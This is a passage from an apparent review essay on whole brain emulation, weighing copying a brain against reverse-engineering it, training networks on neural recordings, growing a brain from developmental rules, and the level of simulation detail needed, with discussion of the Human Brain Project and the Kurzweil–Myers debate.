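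A modeller who treated each neuron as a unit with one output would lose the local signal. But a detailed enough scan would show the triad, and experiments on the cells could then measure how it responds. Researchers have begun to do this. *Biophysical Network Modelling of the dLGN Circuit* includes triads in a detailed model of the part of the thalamus that relays visual signals, even though it describes the role of the whole circuit as "still poorly understood". The copyist's main reply to Byrnes is that experimenters can characterise a component without knowing its purpose.

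The reply works less well for metabotropic receptors. Many receptors act immediately by letting charged particles into the cell, and Byrnes agrees that these are easy to model. A metabotropic receptor starts a chain of chemical reactions inside the cell. These reactions may change how the cell's synapses learn, which genes are active or how much of a signalling chemical the cell makes, and the effects can appear over almost any length of time. A modeller who recorded only the immediate electrical response would miss these effects. Byrnes thinks copying a brain would require working out these reactions for every kind of neuron that has such receptors. He also points to astrocytes, a type of glial cell, in the brain region that controls daily rhythms. Their gene activity rises and falls over the day and influences when the animal moves about.

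Nobody can test every condition. Testing just ten signalling chemicals in every combination of present and absent would take 1,024 conditions for each cell type, before varying the dose or timing. An experimenter who knows when a circuit is active, and what it is for, can choose a few conditions that matter. *Large-Scale Brain Simulation and Disorders of Consciousness* adds that a component's properties change as it interacts with others, so a model of the component alone may not reliably predict what it does in the brain.

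### Counting components and counting functions

Byrnes suggests that copying a brain may be no quicker than understanding it. The case for copying seems to assume that the brain has far fewer kinds of component than kinds of circuit function, which should make it quicker to characterise the neurons than to explain the circuits. Byrnes's examples suggest to him that the two numbers may be about equal, because the brain's components are themselves so varied.

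The available counts support him in part. *Individual thalamic inhibitory interneurons are functionally specialized toward distinct visual features* gives 46 types of output neuron for the mouse retina alone. The Blue Brain Project, a Swiss effort to simulate brain tissue in detail, modelled 0.29 cubic millimetres of rat cortex. The abstract of its 2015 paper, quoted in *Markram's Electric Gland* (Conscious Entities, 2015), lists 55 types of neuron when sorted by shape and 207 when sorted by both shape and electrical behaviour. If every ordered pair of the 55 shapes had its own kind of synapse, that tissue would contain 3,025 kinds.

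On the other hand, the same types may recur across much of the cortex, so N need not keep growing with the volume. The Blue Brain team also did not measure every combination, but filled in its model from sparse data using general principles of how cells and synapses are organised. If such principles are reliable, someone copying a brain needs far fewer than N experiments, although the strange components that Byrnes describes are the most likely exceptions.

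Byrnes also argues that M can't be more than hundreds or perhaps a few thousand, because humans have only about 20,000 protein-coding genes, and these have to build the rest of the body as well as the brain.

This doesn't follow from the number of genes, because genes work in combination. Twenty genes that can each be on or off have more than a million possible patterns of activity, and each pattern could in principle mark out a different circuit. A sounder limit is the amount of information in the whole genome, including the stretches that control when genes are active. The genome has about three billion letters, each one of four, so it can hold at most six billion bits, or 750 megabytes. If, for illustration, 1% of this described circuit functions at 1,000 bits each, there would be room for 60,000 functions. So Byrnes is right that the inborn design is finite, but his figure for M is a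 guess.

Any such limit also applies to N, because the genome has to specify the inborn kinds of neuron and synapse too. A small genome is therefore as much a reason to expect a short list of components as a short list of functions. The counts also don't measure how hard each item is to work out. Measuring how a cell responds might take months, while scientists might argue for decades about what a circuit is for. Reverse-engineering still requires some knowledge of the components, since filling Byrnes's algorithms with one person's memories requires knowing how synapses, and perhaps other parts of the cell, store them. His argument gives copyists good reason not to assume that their route is shorter, but it doesn't show that reverse-engineering is shorter.

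### Finding what is missing

Byrnes has a better argument, which doesn't depend on counting anything. When a model behaves wrongly, its behaviour doesn't show whether somebody measured a value badly, left out a chemical, overlooked a type of cell or chose too coarse a level of detail. Until the simulation matches the brain, Byrnes writes, "you just have a bad model and no clue how to fix it". Even when it matches, nobody can tell whether the match is close enough without knowing what the simulated part is supposed to do in the larger design.

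Byrnes takes gene activity as an example. A few scientists think that neurons store memories through lasting changes in the cell nucleus. Byrnes believes that most learning happens at synapses instead, but he doubts that a model can ignore what the nucleus contributes. Measuring gene activity throughout slices of a human brain would be hard, and may be impossible. If researchers knew what gene activity contributed, they could work out what an emulation would lose without it, and perhaps find an easier substitute. Otherwise, they would have a simulation that disagreed with the data and be unable to tell whether the missing gene activity was the cause or whether it mattered.

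Testing the parts separately wouldn't always reveal a fault. A model of the oxytocin cells that left out the release of oxytocin from dendrites could pass such tests, and only a recording from a nursing rat would expose the error. To debug a copy, researchers would need a broad catalogue of how each circuit behaves in a living animal, in circumstances that matter to the animal. This would be very hard to obtain for a human brain because, as Erin McKiernan pointed out in Scientific American's *Challenges in Simulating a Human Brain*, scientists can only rarely look inside one while it is working.

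Some of Byrnes's other evidence is less persuasive. He quotes a passage from *The Idea of the Brain*, which he says he hasn't checked, about small circuits that have resisted explanation for decades. They include the roughly thirty neurons that control a crustacean's stomach and a motion-detecting circuit in flies, where a detailed wiring map published in 2017 didn't settle which of two old theories was right. But these are mainly failures to explain a circuit, and someone copying a circuit only needs to reproduce it. This objection applies less clearly to the roundworm. It has only 302 neurons, but as Byrnes understands it, nobody has yet simulated all its behaviour.

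Both camps would start by mapping a human connectome, which Byrnes expects to be the slowest and most expensive step. Funders could therefore pay for the map without deciding which camp is right. In Byrnes's plan, after the mapping, researchers work out how the brain functions, discover that the scan lacked something essential, and go back to measure it.

Researchers would have to decide what to record before scanning a brain, because the scan destroys it. If they later discovered that a certain receptor mattered, they could measure it in another brain, which would be good enough for emulating a typical human. For an emulation of one particular person, it might be too late, unless some of the original tissue had survived with its chemistry intact. Anyone planning to copy an individual would therefore need to know what matters before the scan, or record everything that might.

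### The dispute over the Human Brain Project

Neuroscientists had argued about much the same question several years earlier. Henry Markram, who started Blue Brain in 2005, later co-directed the Human Brain Project, a ten-year, billion-euro programme that began in 2013 with support from the European Commission. The plan was to put as much detailed data as possible into a computer and see what emerged. According to McKiernan, Markram said a realistic simulation of a human brain was possible within ten years. He also promised scientists would be able to run drug trials on it.

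In July 2014, nearly 800 neuroscientists signed an open letter questioning the project's science, as Tim Requarth reported in Nautilus. A mediation committee later called for a complete overhaul of the project's scientific goals. The project's leaders replied that the simulation was a tool for organising the world's neuroscience data and that critics had misunderstood. But the committee found that the simulation still made up much of the project's core. Peter Dayan, who sat on the committee, called the simulation "a scientifically misguided endeavor", although he liked the idea of a shared database.

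Edvard Moser, a Nobel laureate who signed the letter, objected that anyone simulating a brain "has to start with some hypothesis about how it works". Requarth explains that a modeller has no way to choose what to include without a question to answer. To study a drug that acts on neurotransmitters, he might have to include molecules, but to study how networks produce thought, he might begin with cells. Eve Marder, who studies small neural circuits, said that a model should reveal general principles through a simpler version of the biology, and should never aim to replicate all of its complexity. She also said that the builders of such a detailed model would have to invent many of the details and would end up with something "as complex as the biological system, but wrong".

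Only part of this counts against emulation. Marder's first objection concerns what scientists should want from a model, and someone who wants a working copy of a brain may not care whether it reveals any principles. Her point about invented details applies fully, because a copy with wrong details may not work. Moser's demand partly applies. Someone copying a brain has a question of sorts, which is whether the model behaves like the original, but still has to specify which behaviour. Scientific American's *Another Perspective on Massive Brain Simulations* had already identified the lack of a clear criterion for success as a potentially fatal flaw in Blue Brain.

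Some of the project's scientists, including Einevoll and Destexhe, argue in *The Scientific Case for Brain Simulations* (2019) that large simulations will probably be indispensable for linking the behaviour of neurons to that of whole brain systems. According to a summary by the Bernstein Network, an association for computational neuroscience, they answer the charge that the project had no hypothesis by calling a brain simulator "a tool, not a hypothesis". Researchers can use it to run many models, each embodying a different idea of how the brain works. This is a fair defence of building simulators, but it implies that somebody still has to supply the ideas.

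They compared their approach to weather forecasting, in which local physics and chemistry yield predictions for the whole globe. A commentary on MindBlog (2015) had already used weather to make nearly the opposite point, arguing that forecasts became good because meteorologists understood how processes at different scales interact, chose carefully which scale to model, and had a specific question, such as whether it would rain tomorrow. Markram later described his aim as building a brain simulation that could serve as a test bed for hypotheses. The neuroscientist Grace Lindsay saw a circularity in this use of a simulation. She told Yong (2019), writing in The Atlantic, that the ideas would already have to be very advanced before anyone could build the simulation.

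The project's main scientific product on the detailed side was Blue Brain's 2015 model of about 31,000 neurons. Some of their collective activity resembled that of real tissue, but *How Blue is the Sky?* warns against treating the resemblance as proof that the model reproduces states that mean anything to an animal. *Towards neuro-inspired symbolic models of cognition* contrasts Markram's hopes with a remark by Dharmendra Modha, whose group had simulated a billion neurons. Modha and his colleagues wrote that "the realistic expectation is not that cognitive function will spontaneously emerge".

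The Human Brain Project's funding ended in 2023 without a detailed simulation of a human brain. *Simulating the whole brain as an alternative way to achieve AGI* counts The Virtual Brain among the project's most successful results. This program uses a set of equations for each brain region instead of modeling individual neurons. Researchers have tested it in French hospitals as an aid to treating epilepsy, and the article describes the results as very positive, though its author is a colleague of the program's leader. If he is right, the project did best where it had a specific question and left out most of the detail, as Moser and Marder would have expected.

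Markram's teams had neither a complete record of the parts nor accurate rules for them, and filled the gaps with estimates. Their experience shows what happens when a team starts simulating before it has the measurements, but it isn't a fair test of whether copying would work with complete ones.

Stiefel and Brooks (2019), in *Why is There No Successful Whole Brain Simulation (Yet)?*, looked for reasons that go beyond one project. They found that no simulation of a complete mammalian brain had come close to explaining even the complexity of animal behaviour, and they suggest four causes:

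| Obstacle | What it means for someone copying a brain |
|---|---|
| The simulations lack a clear hypothesis | He needs a standard of success, but not necessarily a theory of the brain |
| Too few measurements constrain the models' parameters | He needs more and better data, and two very small nervous systems have already shown how hard these are to get |
| Nervous systems have several levels of organisation, which need different methods of study | He has to show that a model of the lower level captures what happens at the higher ones |
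| Each animal's brain is specialised for its own way of life | He has to give the model a suitable body and surroundings, and test it on what the animal actually does |

Better measurement could in principle fix the shortage of data without any understanding of function. The problem of levels is a more serious obstacle to copying a brain. Stiefel and Brooks distinguish leaving out detail, which every model does, from distorting the facts, and they warn that people building supposedly accurate models may slip from omission into distortion. Someone who doesn't know what a detail contributes at the next level up can't easily tell whether they have only left something out or distorted the facts.

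## The case for training or growing a brain model instead

Copying a brain requires a nearly complete list of its parts, and reverse-engineering it requires a theory of what they do. Some researchers hope to avoid both requirements by training a general-purpose network until it behaves like a brain, or by simulating the development and learning that produce a brain.

### Training a network to act like an animal

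An artificial neural network is a program with many adjustable numbers, called parameters. To train it, engineers repeatedly give it examples, measure the error in its output, and change each parameter slightly to reduce that error. They choose the network's general layout and the measure of error, but they don't write the rules it ends up following.

The "Lo-Fi Uploading" proposal, which a reader put forward in reply to Byrnes's essay, would apply this to a whole animal. It extends a technique called distillation, in which engineers train one network to reproduce the outputs of another. The reader argues that engineers already distil people to some extent, because a network that learns from pictures and human-written captions acquires part of the writers' visual ability. The plan starts with a mouse:

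1. Researchers fit out a laboratory with cameras and sensors, including some on the mice, and record what the animals encounter and do.
2. They build a simulated laboratory and a simulated mouse body. The simulation is differentiable, which means that software can calculate how a small change in any parameter would alter the simulated mouse's behaviour.
3. They train a network to control the body until it acts as the real mouse did.
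4. They train a second network to predict the first one's parameters from a scan of the mouse's brain.
5. They combine the two, so that the model can draw on whatever scans and recordings exist.

The reader says this approach doesn't strictly require any neuroscience, though knowing how brains are organised would help engineers choose a good layout and keep the training affordable. Details like the distribution of receptors, which worry Byrnes, would matter only through their effects on behaviour. The closest work so far is a model of one part of a mouse's brain, and it doesn't control a body.

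### A trained model of the mouse visual cortex

Wang, Fahey and colleagues (2025), in *Foundation model of neural activity predicts response to new stimulus types*, trained a network to predict how neurons in the mouse visual cortex respond to video. A foundation model is a network trained once on a large body of data and then adapted to many uses. The mice, on a treadmill with their heads held still, watched videos while a microscope recorded calcium signals, which rise when a neuron fires, from about 135,000 neurons in 14 mice. They trained the shared part of the model on data from eight of the mice, covering about 66,000 neurons and more than 900 minutes of video.

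The model has four parts. One uses eye position to calculate what the mouse saw, and another tracks running speed and pupil size, which indicate how alert the mouse was. A core network turns this information into 512 visual features. The last part, the readout, predicts each neuron's activity from a weighted combination of those features at one point in the visual field. To model a new mouse, Wang and colleagues kept the core unchanged and fitted only the other three parts.

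Each neuron's score starts with the correlation between its predicted response and its average real response over repeated showings of the same video. Dividing this by the highest correlation a perfect model could achieve, given how much the neuron's responses vary by chance, makes a perfect score 1. With less than 30 minutes of video from a new mouse, the adapted models had a median score above 0.65 on videos not used in training. Models trained from scratch on a single mouse needed more than an hour of video to reach that score.

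The models were trained only on natural video, but they also worked on still photographs, drifting striped patches, flashing dots and patterned noise, which they could not have done by only memorising their training videos. For the striped patches, 16 minutes of video from a new mouse was enough for a median score above 0.55. In the 11% of neurons with the sharpest preference for lines at a certain angle, the model's estimate of that angle was typically within about 4 degrees of the real one.

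The lo-fi proposal assumes that records of what a brain does carry traces of how it is built. Wang and colleagues found such traces for one mouse, whose recorded piece of cortex other researchers had also mapped under an electron microscope. Using only a neuron's readout weights, a simple classifier identified which of four visual areas the neuron belonged to with 68% accuracy, against 25% by chance. It identified the neuron's type, out of 11, with only 32% accuracy, against 9% by chance. Other studies of this mouse found that the weights also help to predict which neurons connect.

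The model leaves out most of what a mouse does. It covers only parts of the visual system during passive viewing. Its training data came from excitatory neurons, and the microscope took six or seven images a second, too few to separate individual spikes. Running speed and pupil size are inputs to the model, so it doesn't predict what the mouse will do next. A correlation of 0.65 corresponds to only about 42% of the variation that a perfect model could explain.

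More data improves these models, but slowly. In *OmniMouse*, Willeke, Turishcheva and colleagues (2026) trained networks on recordings of over 2.3 million neurons from 73 mice. They judged predictions against single showings of a stimulus, without correcting for noise, so their scores are lower than those of Wang and colleagues and not comparable with them. Their best model predicted the next second of activity from the previous second and the video with a correlation of 0.34. The correlation rose to 0.37 when they replaced the past activity with the current activity of 256 other neurons. Enlarging the networks beyond 80 million parameters barely improved the predictions, which suggests that the recordings were the limit. Yet going from the smallest set of recordings to the full 323 sessions raised one five-million-parameter model's score for predicting the next second only from 0.25 to 0.32.

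Willeke and colleagues suggest, by analogy with language models, that much richer data might produce sudden new abilities, but their own curves show gradual improvement. Their networks were better at reading behaviour from neural activity, and the best one achieved an average correlation of 0.77, but the behaviour was limited to running and changes in the pupil's size and position. Willeke and colleagues say it is unclear whether the approach would extend to anything more complex.

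### The same predictions from different internal workings

A trained network can predict a neuron's activity without working as the brain does. In *Manifolds and Modules*, Bertram, Dyballa and colleagues (2025) examined the inside of the model that Wang and colleagues had built. They showed it moving stripes, lines and dots, recorded the responses of its artificial units, and compared them with recordings from the retina and visual cortex of mice.

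The early layers did not resemble a retina, though one might expect them to. In a real retina, different stimuli produce different patterns of activity over time, but these layers mostly registered which features were present and how strongly. Some units responded strongly to everything, which Bertram and colleagues traced to how the software pads the edges of an image. The later, recurrent layers, which carry information from one moment to the next, were closer to the biology. The readout then matched real neurons by combining many specialised features, which Bertram and colleagues contrast with "biologically plausible mechanisms".

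In *Author Correction*, Wang, Fahey and colleagues (2026) explain that the model they analysed in the original paper contains four parallel versions of most of its parts and averages their predictions. This is a common way to make a network more accurate, and it didn't affect their results, but it is another difference from a brain, since no one thinks a mouse has four parallel visual cortices.

In *Beyond Neural Activity Prediction*, Lima, Beyeler and colleagues (2026) asked how much accurate predictions determine what happens inside a model. They trained eight networks with different layouts on the same recordings from three freely moving mice, and then tested whether a simple classifier could tell the angle of a striped pattern from each network's internal activity. Two of the networks predicted neural activity about equally well, with scores of 0.527 and 0.533. But the classifier picked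 the correct one of eight angles 78% of the time for the first network and 61% for the second.

Across all eight networks, however, those that predicted neurons better also had internal activity that contained more information about angle and contrast, with correlations of 0.79 and 0.88. Better prediction seems to push networks towards similar internal representations, at least for simple visual features, though with only eight networks the evidence is suggestive at most.

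Whether the internal differences matter depends on what the model is for. They do not matter if it only has to predict responses to ordinary videos, but they do if researchers want to know what a drug would do. A copied brain would contain the receptors the drug acts on. A trained network has no such part, so it could predict the effect only if its training data included similar drugs. Learning raises the same problem. The core of the mouse model has fixed parameters, but a mouse's synapses change with experience, so a network that matches a mouse today will match it next month only if it also models how the mouse learns.

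### How far recordings answer the diary objection

Zanichelli and colleagues' example of the diary-trained model that makes up missing memories is an objection to the whole training approach, because many different brains could have written the same diary. A million words of text take about 50 million bits, while a full list of a human brain's connections would take millions of billions of bits.

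*Thoughts on Uploading*, an essay by someone with a neuroscience background who now works on AI, accepts a version of this. It estimates that it would be fairly easy "to get to 80%" in reproducing a person's behaviour, but that going further would require transferring all the person's memories of events, which seems much harder. It treats this as possible in principle but gives no method.

Recordings of neurons partly answer the objection, because they show activity inside the brain as well as its output. Two brains that would write the same diary might still differ in their recorded activity while writing it. The recordings for *OmniMouse* contain more than 150 billion measurements.

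The recordings contain an average of only about 65,000 measurements for each of the 2.3 million neurons, or between one and three hours of activity. A recording provides direct evidence only of what the brain did during that time. If a mouse has learned to fear a certain smell but doesn't encounter it during those hours, the synapses that store the fear may have no detectable effect on the recorded activity. Researchers could present more smells, or ask a person to recall one memory after another, but they could not cover everything learned in a lifetime.

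Researchers also can't yet record everything, even briefly. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, calcium imaging can now record about a million neurons in a mouse's cortex, but no method has captured single spikes in more than 90% of any animal's neurons at once. Zanichelli and colleagues also note that passive recordings often fail to determine a model's parameters uniquely. The two-neuron circuit described earlier illustrates the problem, because a model with the wrong recovery rate kept perfect time until something disturbed it. Stimulating or silencing chosen neurons and recording the response would rule out more of the wrong models.

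The lo-fi proposal has a better answer in its fourth step, a network that predicts parameters from a scan. If memories lie in the synapses, a scan would include even the memories that the animal never used during the recording. But this second network would have to be trained on many brains for which researchers had both a scan and the parameters. Each mouse would provide one example, and humans would provide almost none, because nobody can record that many neurons in a person. Zanichelli and colleagues call inferring function from structure an unsolved problem.

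Training a model that depends on a brain scan for its memories is close to copying the brain. The remaining difference is that software would learn how to translate anatomy into a working model, instead of scientists measuring the rules for each cell type. Today's data are too sparse to do this for a mammal, but researchers have already combined the two approaches on a small scale, for example by training networks with a fly's wiring on visual tasks.

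### Growing a brain from rules

Every human brain grows from far less information than it would take to describe the grown brain. A growth simulation would try to exploit this by starting with rules for how cells divide, move, send out fibres and form synapses, and for how the synapses then change with use. If the rules were right, odd components such as the three-way synapses of the thalamus would appear in the simulated brain for the same reasons as in a real one, and nobody would have to list them.

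The difference in size is easy to calculate. At two bits for each of its 3.1 billion base pairs, the human genome holds at most 6.2 billion bits. Now suppose that someone wrote out the brain's wiring by giving the target of every synapse. Picking out one neuron among 86 billion takes log<sub>2</sub>(86 billion), or about 36.3 bits. For 170 trillion synapses, the list would come to:

170 trillion × 36.3 bits ≈ 6.2 million billion bits

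That is about a million times what the genome can hold.

The figure is an upper bound on the information in the wiring, because such a list could describe any wiring at all, even one in which every synapse had landed on a random neuron somewhere in the brain. Real wiring is more regular, and regularities allow a shorter description. The order in which the list gives a neuron's synapses is irrelevant, for instance, and most neurons connect mainly to others nearby. The last row of this table assumes, purely for illustration, that every neuron chooses its targets from 100,000 neighbours:

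| What the list allows | Bits per synapse | Total, in millions of billions of bits | Multiple of the genome's capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any target, with the synapses in order | 36.3 | 6.2 | 1,000,000 |
| Any target, ignoring the order | 26.8 | 4.6 | 740,000 |
| Only nearby targets, ignoring the order | 7.1 | 1.2 | 200,000 |

(The bound covers only which neuron connects to which. The strength of each synapse and the properties of each cell would take more.)

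The genome is far too small to hold even the shortest list of the brain's connections, but it can hold rules that produce them. About a million fibres run from each human eye to the brain, and listing a separate target for each among a million cells would take about 20 million bits. But if the fibres and their targets carry chemical labels that vary gradually across the eye and across the target region, a single rule, "grow towards the matching label", puts every fibre in roughly the right place, and neural activity can then correct the errors.

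Experience and chance must determine whatever wiring the rules leave open. If the wiring is anywhere near as irregular as the table allows, experience can't account for most of the list. To fill even the shortest version in 30 years, a person would have to store 1.3 million bits every second, awake or asleep. So either real wiring follows rules much more closely than the table assumes, or much of it is accidental. Accidental detail isn't a problem for someone who wants a typical human brain, because identical twins start with the same genome and end up with different wiring, yet both of their brains work.

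### The argument between Kurzweil and Myers

In August 2010, the inventor Ray Kurzweil and the biologist PZ Myers argued publicly about what the size of the genome implies. According to a press report that a reader quoted on Slashdot's *Ray Kurzweil Does Not Understand the Brain* (2010), Kurzweil claimed that the brain's design is in the genome. By his figures, the genome's 800 million bytes compress to about 50 million when software removes the repetition, and about half of those, 25 million bytes or a million lines of code, concern the brain.

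Myers called the premise "utterly false" in a post that Gizmodo republished as *Ray Kurzweil does not understand the brain*. He wrote that the genome contains "a collection of molecular tools wrapped up in bits of conditional logic". These make cells respond to each other and to their surroundings. Biologists understand only a tiny fraction of the interactions that shape the brain.

Kurzweil replied that the report had misrepresented him. He said he had never proposed to reverse-engineer the brain by reading the genome, and had cited the genome's size only to argue that the brain's design is simpler than some theorists believe. The NESS (2010), a sceptics' website, pointed out that he and Myers therefore agreed that reverse-engineering a brain requires studying it. They still disagreed about whether the genome's size limits the brain's complexity. Myers (2010), in *Kurzweil still doesn’t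 understand the brain*, answered that the genome is only a seed, and that the many interactions that follow add more and more information.

Kurzweil has a better case on this last point than Myers allows. If a process follows fixed rules without chance or outside input, its result contains no more information than the rules and the starting state, however complicated it looks. For example, a short program can print a billion digits of pi. Interactions between cells add information in this sense only when they involve chance or outside signals, which a simulator could supply with random numbers and a simulated environment.

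But Kurzweil's million lines of code don't follow from the size of the genome, because the length of a program depends on the machine that runs it. A gene specifies the sequence of a protein, and physics determines how the protein folds, what it sticks to and how fast it reacts. In a living cell, this happens without further instructions. A programmer would have to calculate it from basic physics, which is far too slow for a whole embryo, or write more rules for thousands of kinds of molecule. Kurzweil's figure doesn't include those rules, and most of them are still unknown. So the small genome is good evidence that cells can build a brain from a compact set of instructions, but poor evidence that anybody could soon write the brain's inborn design as a computer program.

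### Understanding the rules instead of the result

In *A Critique of Pure Learning* (2019), the neuroscientist Anthony Zador drew a different lesson from the same numbers. Many animals can walk, hide or hunt soon after birth, so these skills must depend on inborn wiring rather than experience. A roundworm's 302 neurons have around 7,000 synapses, and a complete list of their targets would take up less than a thousandth of its genome. In animals with large brains, the genome is too small to hold such a list, a limit Zador calls the genomic bottleneck. These animals have to inherit compact wiring rules instead, and Zador suggests that the bottleneck favours wiring that works in many situations over wiring that suits only one.

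He and his colleagues later tested the idea on artificial networks in *Encoding Innate Ability Through a Genomic Bottleneck* (2024). They used a small network as the "genome" to generate the connection strengths of a network with orders of magnitude more parameters. Before any training, some of the generated networks performed almost as well as an ordinary network does after training. This shows that compact rules can produce useful wiring, but it doesn't help find the rules that human development follows.

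Timothy Lillicrap and Konrad Kording, a co-author of the microprocessor study, argued in *What Does It Mean to Understand a Neural Network?* (2019) that scientists should look for the rules by which brains develop and learn. A programmer can write, in under 100 lines of code, a network that learns to recognise objects. After training, the network has millions of connection strengths, and nobody can summarise what they do. Lillicrap and Kording conjecture that the brain's rules may likewise be much simpler than the circuits they produce.

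If they are right, the builders of a growth simulation would need to know how a brain comes to be wired, but not what each circuit does. Neither of the main camps asks for this kind of understanding. However, the comparison with artificial networks makes the idea look simpler than it is. Those 100 lines rely on large software libraries and work only with a suitable collection of pictures and a measure of error that the programmer has chosen. For a brain, researchers would have to discover the equivalents of all three.

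### What a grown brain would be like

A successful growth simulation would produce a brain that thinks and learns like a human's, but it would not reproduce a particular person. Starting from a living person's genome would produce, at best, something like that person's identical twin. Reproducing the person's memories would also require a record of everything they had seen, heard and done, and of the chance events that determined which synapses formed, and no such record exists. On Sandberg and Bostrom's scale, growth could produce a species-generic emulation, but an individual emulation would require a scan or something equally detailed.

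Even a generic brain would need a childhood, because its circuits would not develop normally without normal experience. The simulation would therefore have to include a growing body, a varied environment and other people. Researchers can study this need in simpler animals. Justin Wood, at Indiana University, raises newborn chicks in completely controlled surroundings and trains AI models on the same visual input, so that he can compare what each can learn from it.

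Growing a brain model may also require simulating more biology than copying a brain does. Someone who copies an adult brain can record where each neuron ended up and ignore how it got there. A simulation of development has to include the division and migration of cells, the chemical signals that guide nerve fibres, the genes that switch on and off, and the hormones that reach the brain from the rest of the body. A model that only has to run an adult brain for an hour could leave out many of these.

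A team could replace much of this chemistry with simpler rules that lead to the same wiring. To choose those rules, it would need to know which features of development matter to the finished brain, the sort of knowledge Byrnes says a copyist lacks. Mistakes would also take a long time to appear. An error in a rule that acts before birth might not show up until the simulation had run through years of childhood, and then only as a difficulty with language or planning.

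## Which level of detail a simulation needs

Someone copying a brain must decide what to record, and someone growing one must decide which chemistry simpler rules can replace. Both need to know how small a detail can be and still affect what the brain does. Tracking every atom would avoid the question but take far too much data and computing power. The case for copying assumes that some level of detail coarser than atoms is enough, but Sandberg and Bostrom don't claim to know which level that is.

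### Scale separation

A simulation can ignore detail below some cut-off if the system has scale separation. When two processes differ by orders of magnitude in size, energy or duration, they can become uncoupled, and a model of the larger process then doesn't need to track the smaller one. Sandberg and Bostrom give the example of a laser, in which a huge number of atoms interact with an oscillating electromagnetic field. The light forms patterns called modes, and a physicist can use equations that leave out the individual atoms to predict accurately how the modes grow and decay. Similarly, a computer emulator can track ones and zeros and ignore the currents in the original circuits.

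A turbulent fluid has no clear separation between large and small scales. Swirls of every size feed energy into one another, so a modeller has no natural level of detail at which to stop. Engineers can estimate the average drag on a wing without following every eddy, though they can't say where a particular eddy will be a minute later. Sandberg and Bostrom therefore slightly overstate the case when they conclude that nobody can predict the large-scale flow without simulating all of the small-scale flow.

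The notation from the start of the report shows why a model fails if it stops above the level that matters. Let x be the part of the brain's state that the model includes, such as the voltage of each neuron, and let y be the finer detail that it leaves out. The real brain follows

x(t+1) = f(I, x(t), y(t))

The model's rule F can depend only on I and x. Suppose two brains have the same I and x but different y, and this makes them behave differently. F will give both the same next state, so it must be wrong about at least one. Measuring x more accurately won't help. Such a model might still reproduce some phenomena at its own scale, but it couldn't emulate the whole brain.

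A simulation can safely leave out a detail if its effects are too small to matter, or if the variables the simulation tracks determine it, as when a fast chemical reaction always settles at a level set by the voltage. It can also replace random detail with random numbers that have the same statistics. Leaving out a detail causes errors when the detail lasts, affects behaviour and can't be worked out from the tracked variables. For example, a model that tracked only voltages would miss the trace that lets a rat connect a taste with an illness hours later.

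Sandberg and Bostrom suggest several places where the brain might have a cut-off, a level below which a simulation can leave out the details. At the synapse, a simple description of how signals pass and how connection strengths change might replace the detailed chemistry. Within the cell, a model might track concentrations instead of individual molecules. They think it less likely that a model could ignore single neurons and track only small columns of them. If the brain had no cut-off, they write, whole brain emulation would be infeasible.

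### The levels in the roadmap

The roadmap lists eleven levels of detail, adapted from a scheme that John Fiala proposed at the 2007 workshop. They are numbered separately from the levels of success described earlier, and a higher number means finer detail. Each level from 4 to 10 adds to the one before it.

| Level of detail | What the model represents | What it leaves out | Data it needs |
|---|---|---|---|
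| 1. Computational modules | Information and the steps that process it | Neurons and anatomy | A theory of what each part of the mind computes |
| 2. Brain regions | Each region as a module linked to others | Neurons and individual differences in wiring | A map of the links between regions, and an account of what each region does |
| 3. Populations | Average activity of neurons or groups of neurons | The timing of single spikes | Connections between neurons or groups, and their typical activity |
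| 4. Spiking network | Each neuron's spikes and the changing state of its synapses | Most events inside the cell, including those in separate dendrites | A connectome, synaptic strengths and the firing properties of each cell type |
| 5. Electrophysiology (compartment models) | Voltages, currents, ion channels, ion concentrations and the state of modulation | Most of the cell's chemistry | Cell shapes, and the kinds of channel in each part of the cell |
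| 6. Metabolome | Concentrations of neurotransmitters and of metabolites, the small molecules of the cell's chemistry | Changes in proteins and gene activity | Concentrations and reaction rates in each compartment |
| 7. Proteome | Concentrations of proteins, and gene activity | How proteins assemble and where they sit | Protein and gene measurements for each kind of cell, or each cell |
| 8–9. Protein complexes | How proteins join together, and where the complexes lie | The random motion of single molecules | Maps of proteins on a scale of nanometres |
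| 10. Single molecules | The position and random behaviour of each molecule | Quantum effects | The type and position of every molecule |
| 11. Quantum | Quantum interactions within and between molecules | Nothing thought to matter | A quantum state that physics may prevent anyone from scanning |

A simulation's level of detail affects both how many facts it needs and how complicated those facts are. A molecular model needs a vast number of simple facts, such as where each molecule is, while a model of brain regions needs a small number of very complicated ones.

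An informal poll at the workshop produced a rough consensus that emulation would need level 4, 5 or 6. Two participants were more hopeful about coarser models. Two others thought that an emulation might need elements of level 8 or 9 at first, although most of a mature emulation could run at level 4 or 5. Fiala thought that capturing what is specific to one person's brain would take at least level 4, while other participants put that minimum at level 5. Fiala expected to need level 6 or finer to capture everything that ion channels, chemical messengers inside the cell, changing proteins and unreliable synapses contribute to computation. The roadmap's acknowledgements name only 13 participants, including philosophers and an economist, so the poll records what some informed people believed and isn't much evidence about brains.

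Sandberg and Bostrom allow for different levels of detail in different parts of the brain, so a model could use compartments for the oxytocin cells that fire in bursts during nursing and simpler neurons elsewhere. The available measurements also limit the choice of level. University of Warwick's *How close are we to a digital twin human brain* describes a "measurement-defined emulation scale", which ranks a model by how detailed, complete and updatable its data are, rather than by its number of neurons alone. If the builders of a model with 86 billion compartment neurons had guessed most of the ion channels, there would be no more reason to think it accurate than a level 4 model, even though it might look like level 5.

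### What one cortical neuron does

A typical point neuron in a level 4 model adds up its inputs and fires when the total crosses a threshold. Real neurons in the cortex seem to do more than this. According to *Dendrites and Efficiency*, Poirazi and Mel showed in 2003 that an artificial network needs at least two layers to predict how one pyramidal neuron, a common type of excitatory cell, responds to its inputs. One layer stands for the dendrites, which transform their inputs separately, and the other for the cell body, which combines the results. Later experiments found calcium channels that make some dendrites respond most strongly to inputs just at their threshold and less to stronger ones. Such a dendrite can respond to either of two inputs alone but not to both together, which a typical point neuron cannot do.

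Beniaguev, Segev and London (2020), in *Single Cortical Neurons as Deep Artificial Neural Networks*, measured how complicated a neuron is by how large an artificial network has to be to imitate it. They used a detailed compartment model of a pyramidal neuron from a rat's cortex, with 12 types of ion channel in its dendrites. They fed the model random patterns of excitation and inhibition, recorded its spikes and voltage, and trained networks to predict both from the same inputs, one millisecond at a time.

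The score for predicted spikes is the chance that the network gives a higher spike probability to a randomly chosen millisecond with a spike than to a randomly chosen millisecond without one. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. The table gives the network size that worked for each target.

| Target | Network that imitated it | Score for spikes |
|---|---|---|
| Point neuron | One hidden unit | 0.997 |
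| Detailed rat neuron without NMDA receptors | One hidden layer of 128 units | 0.991 |
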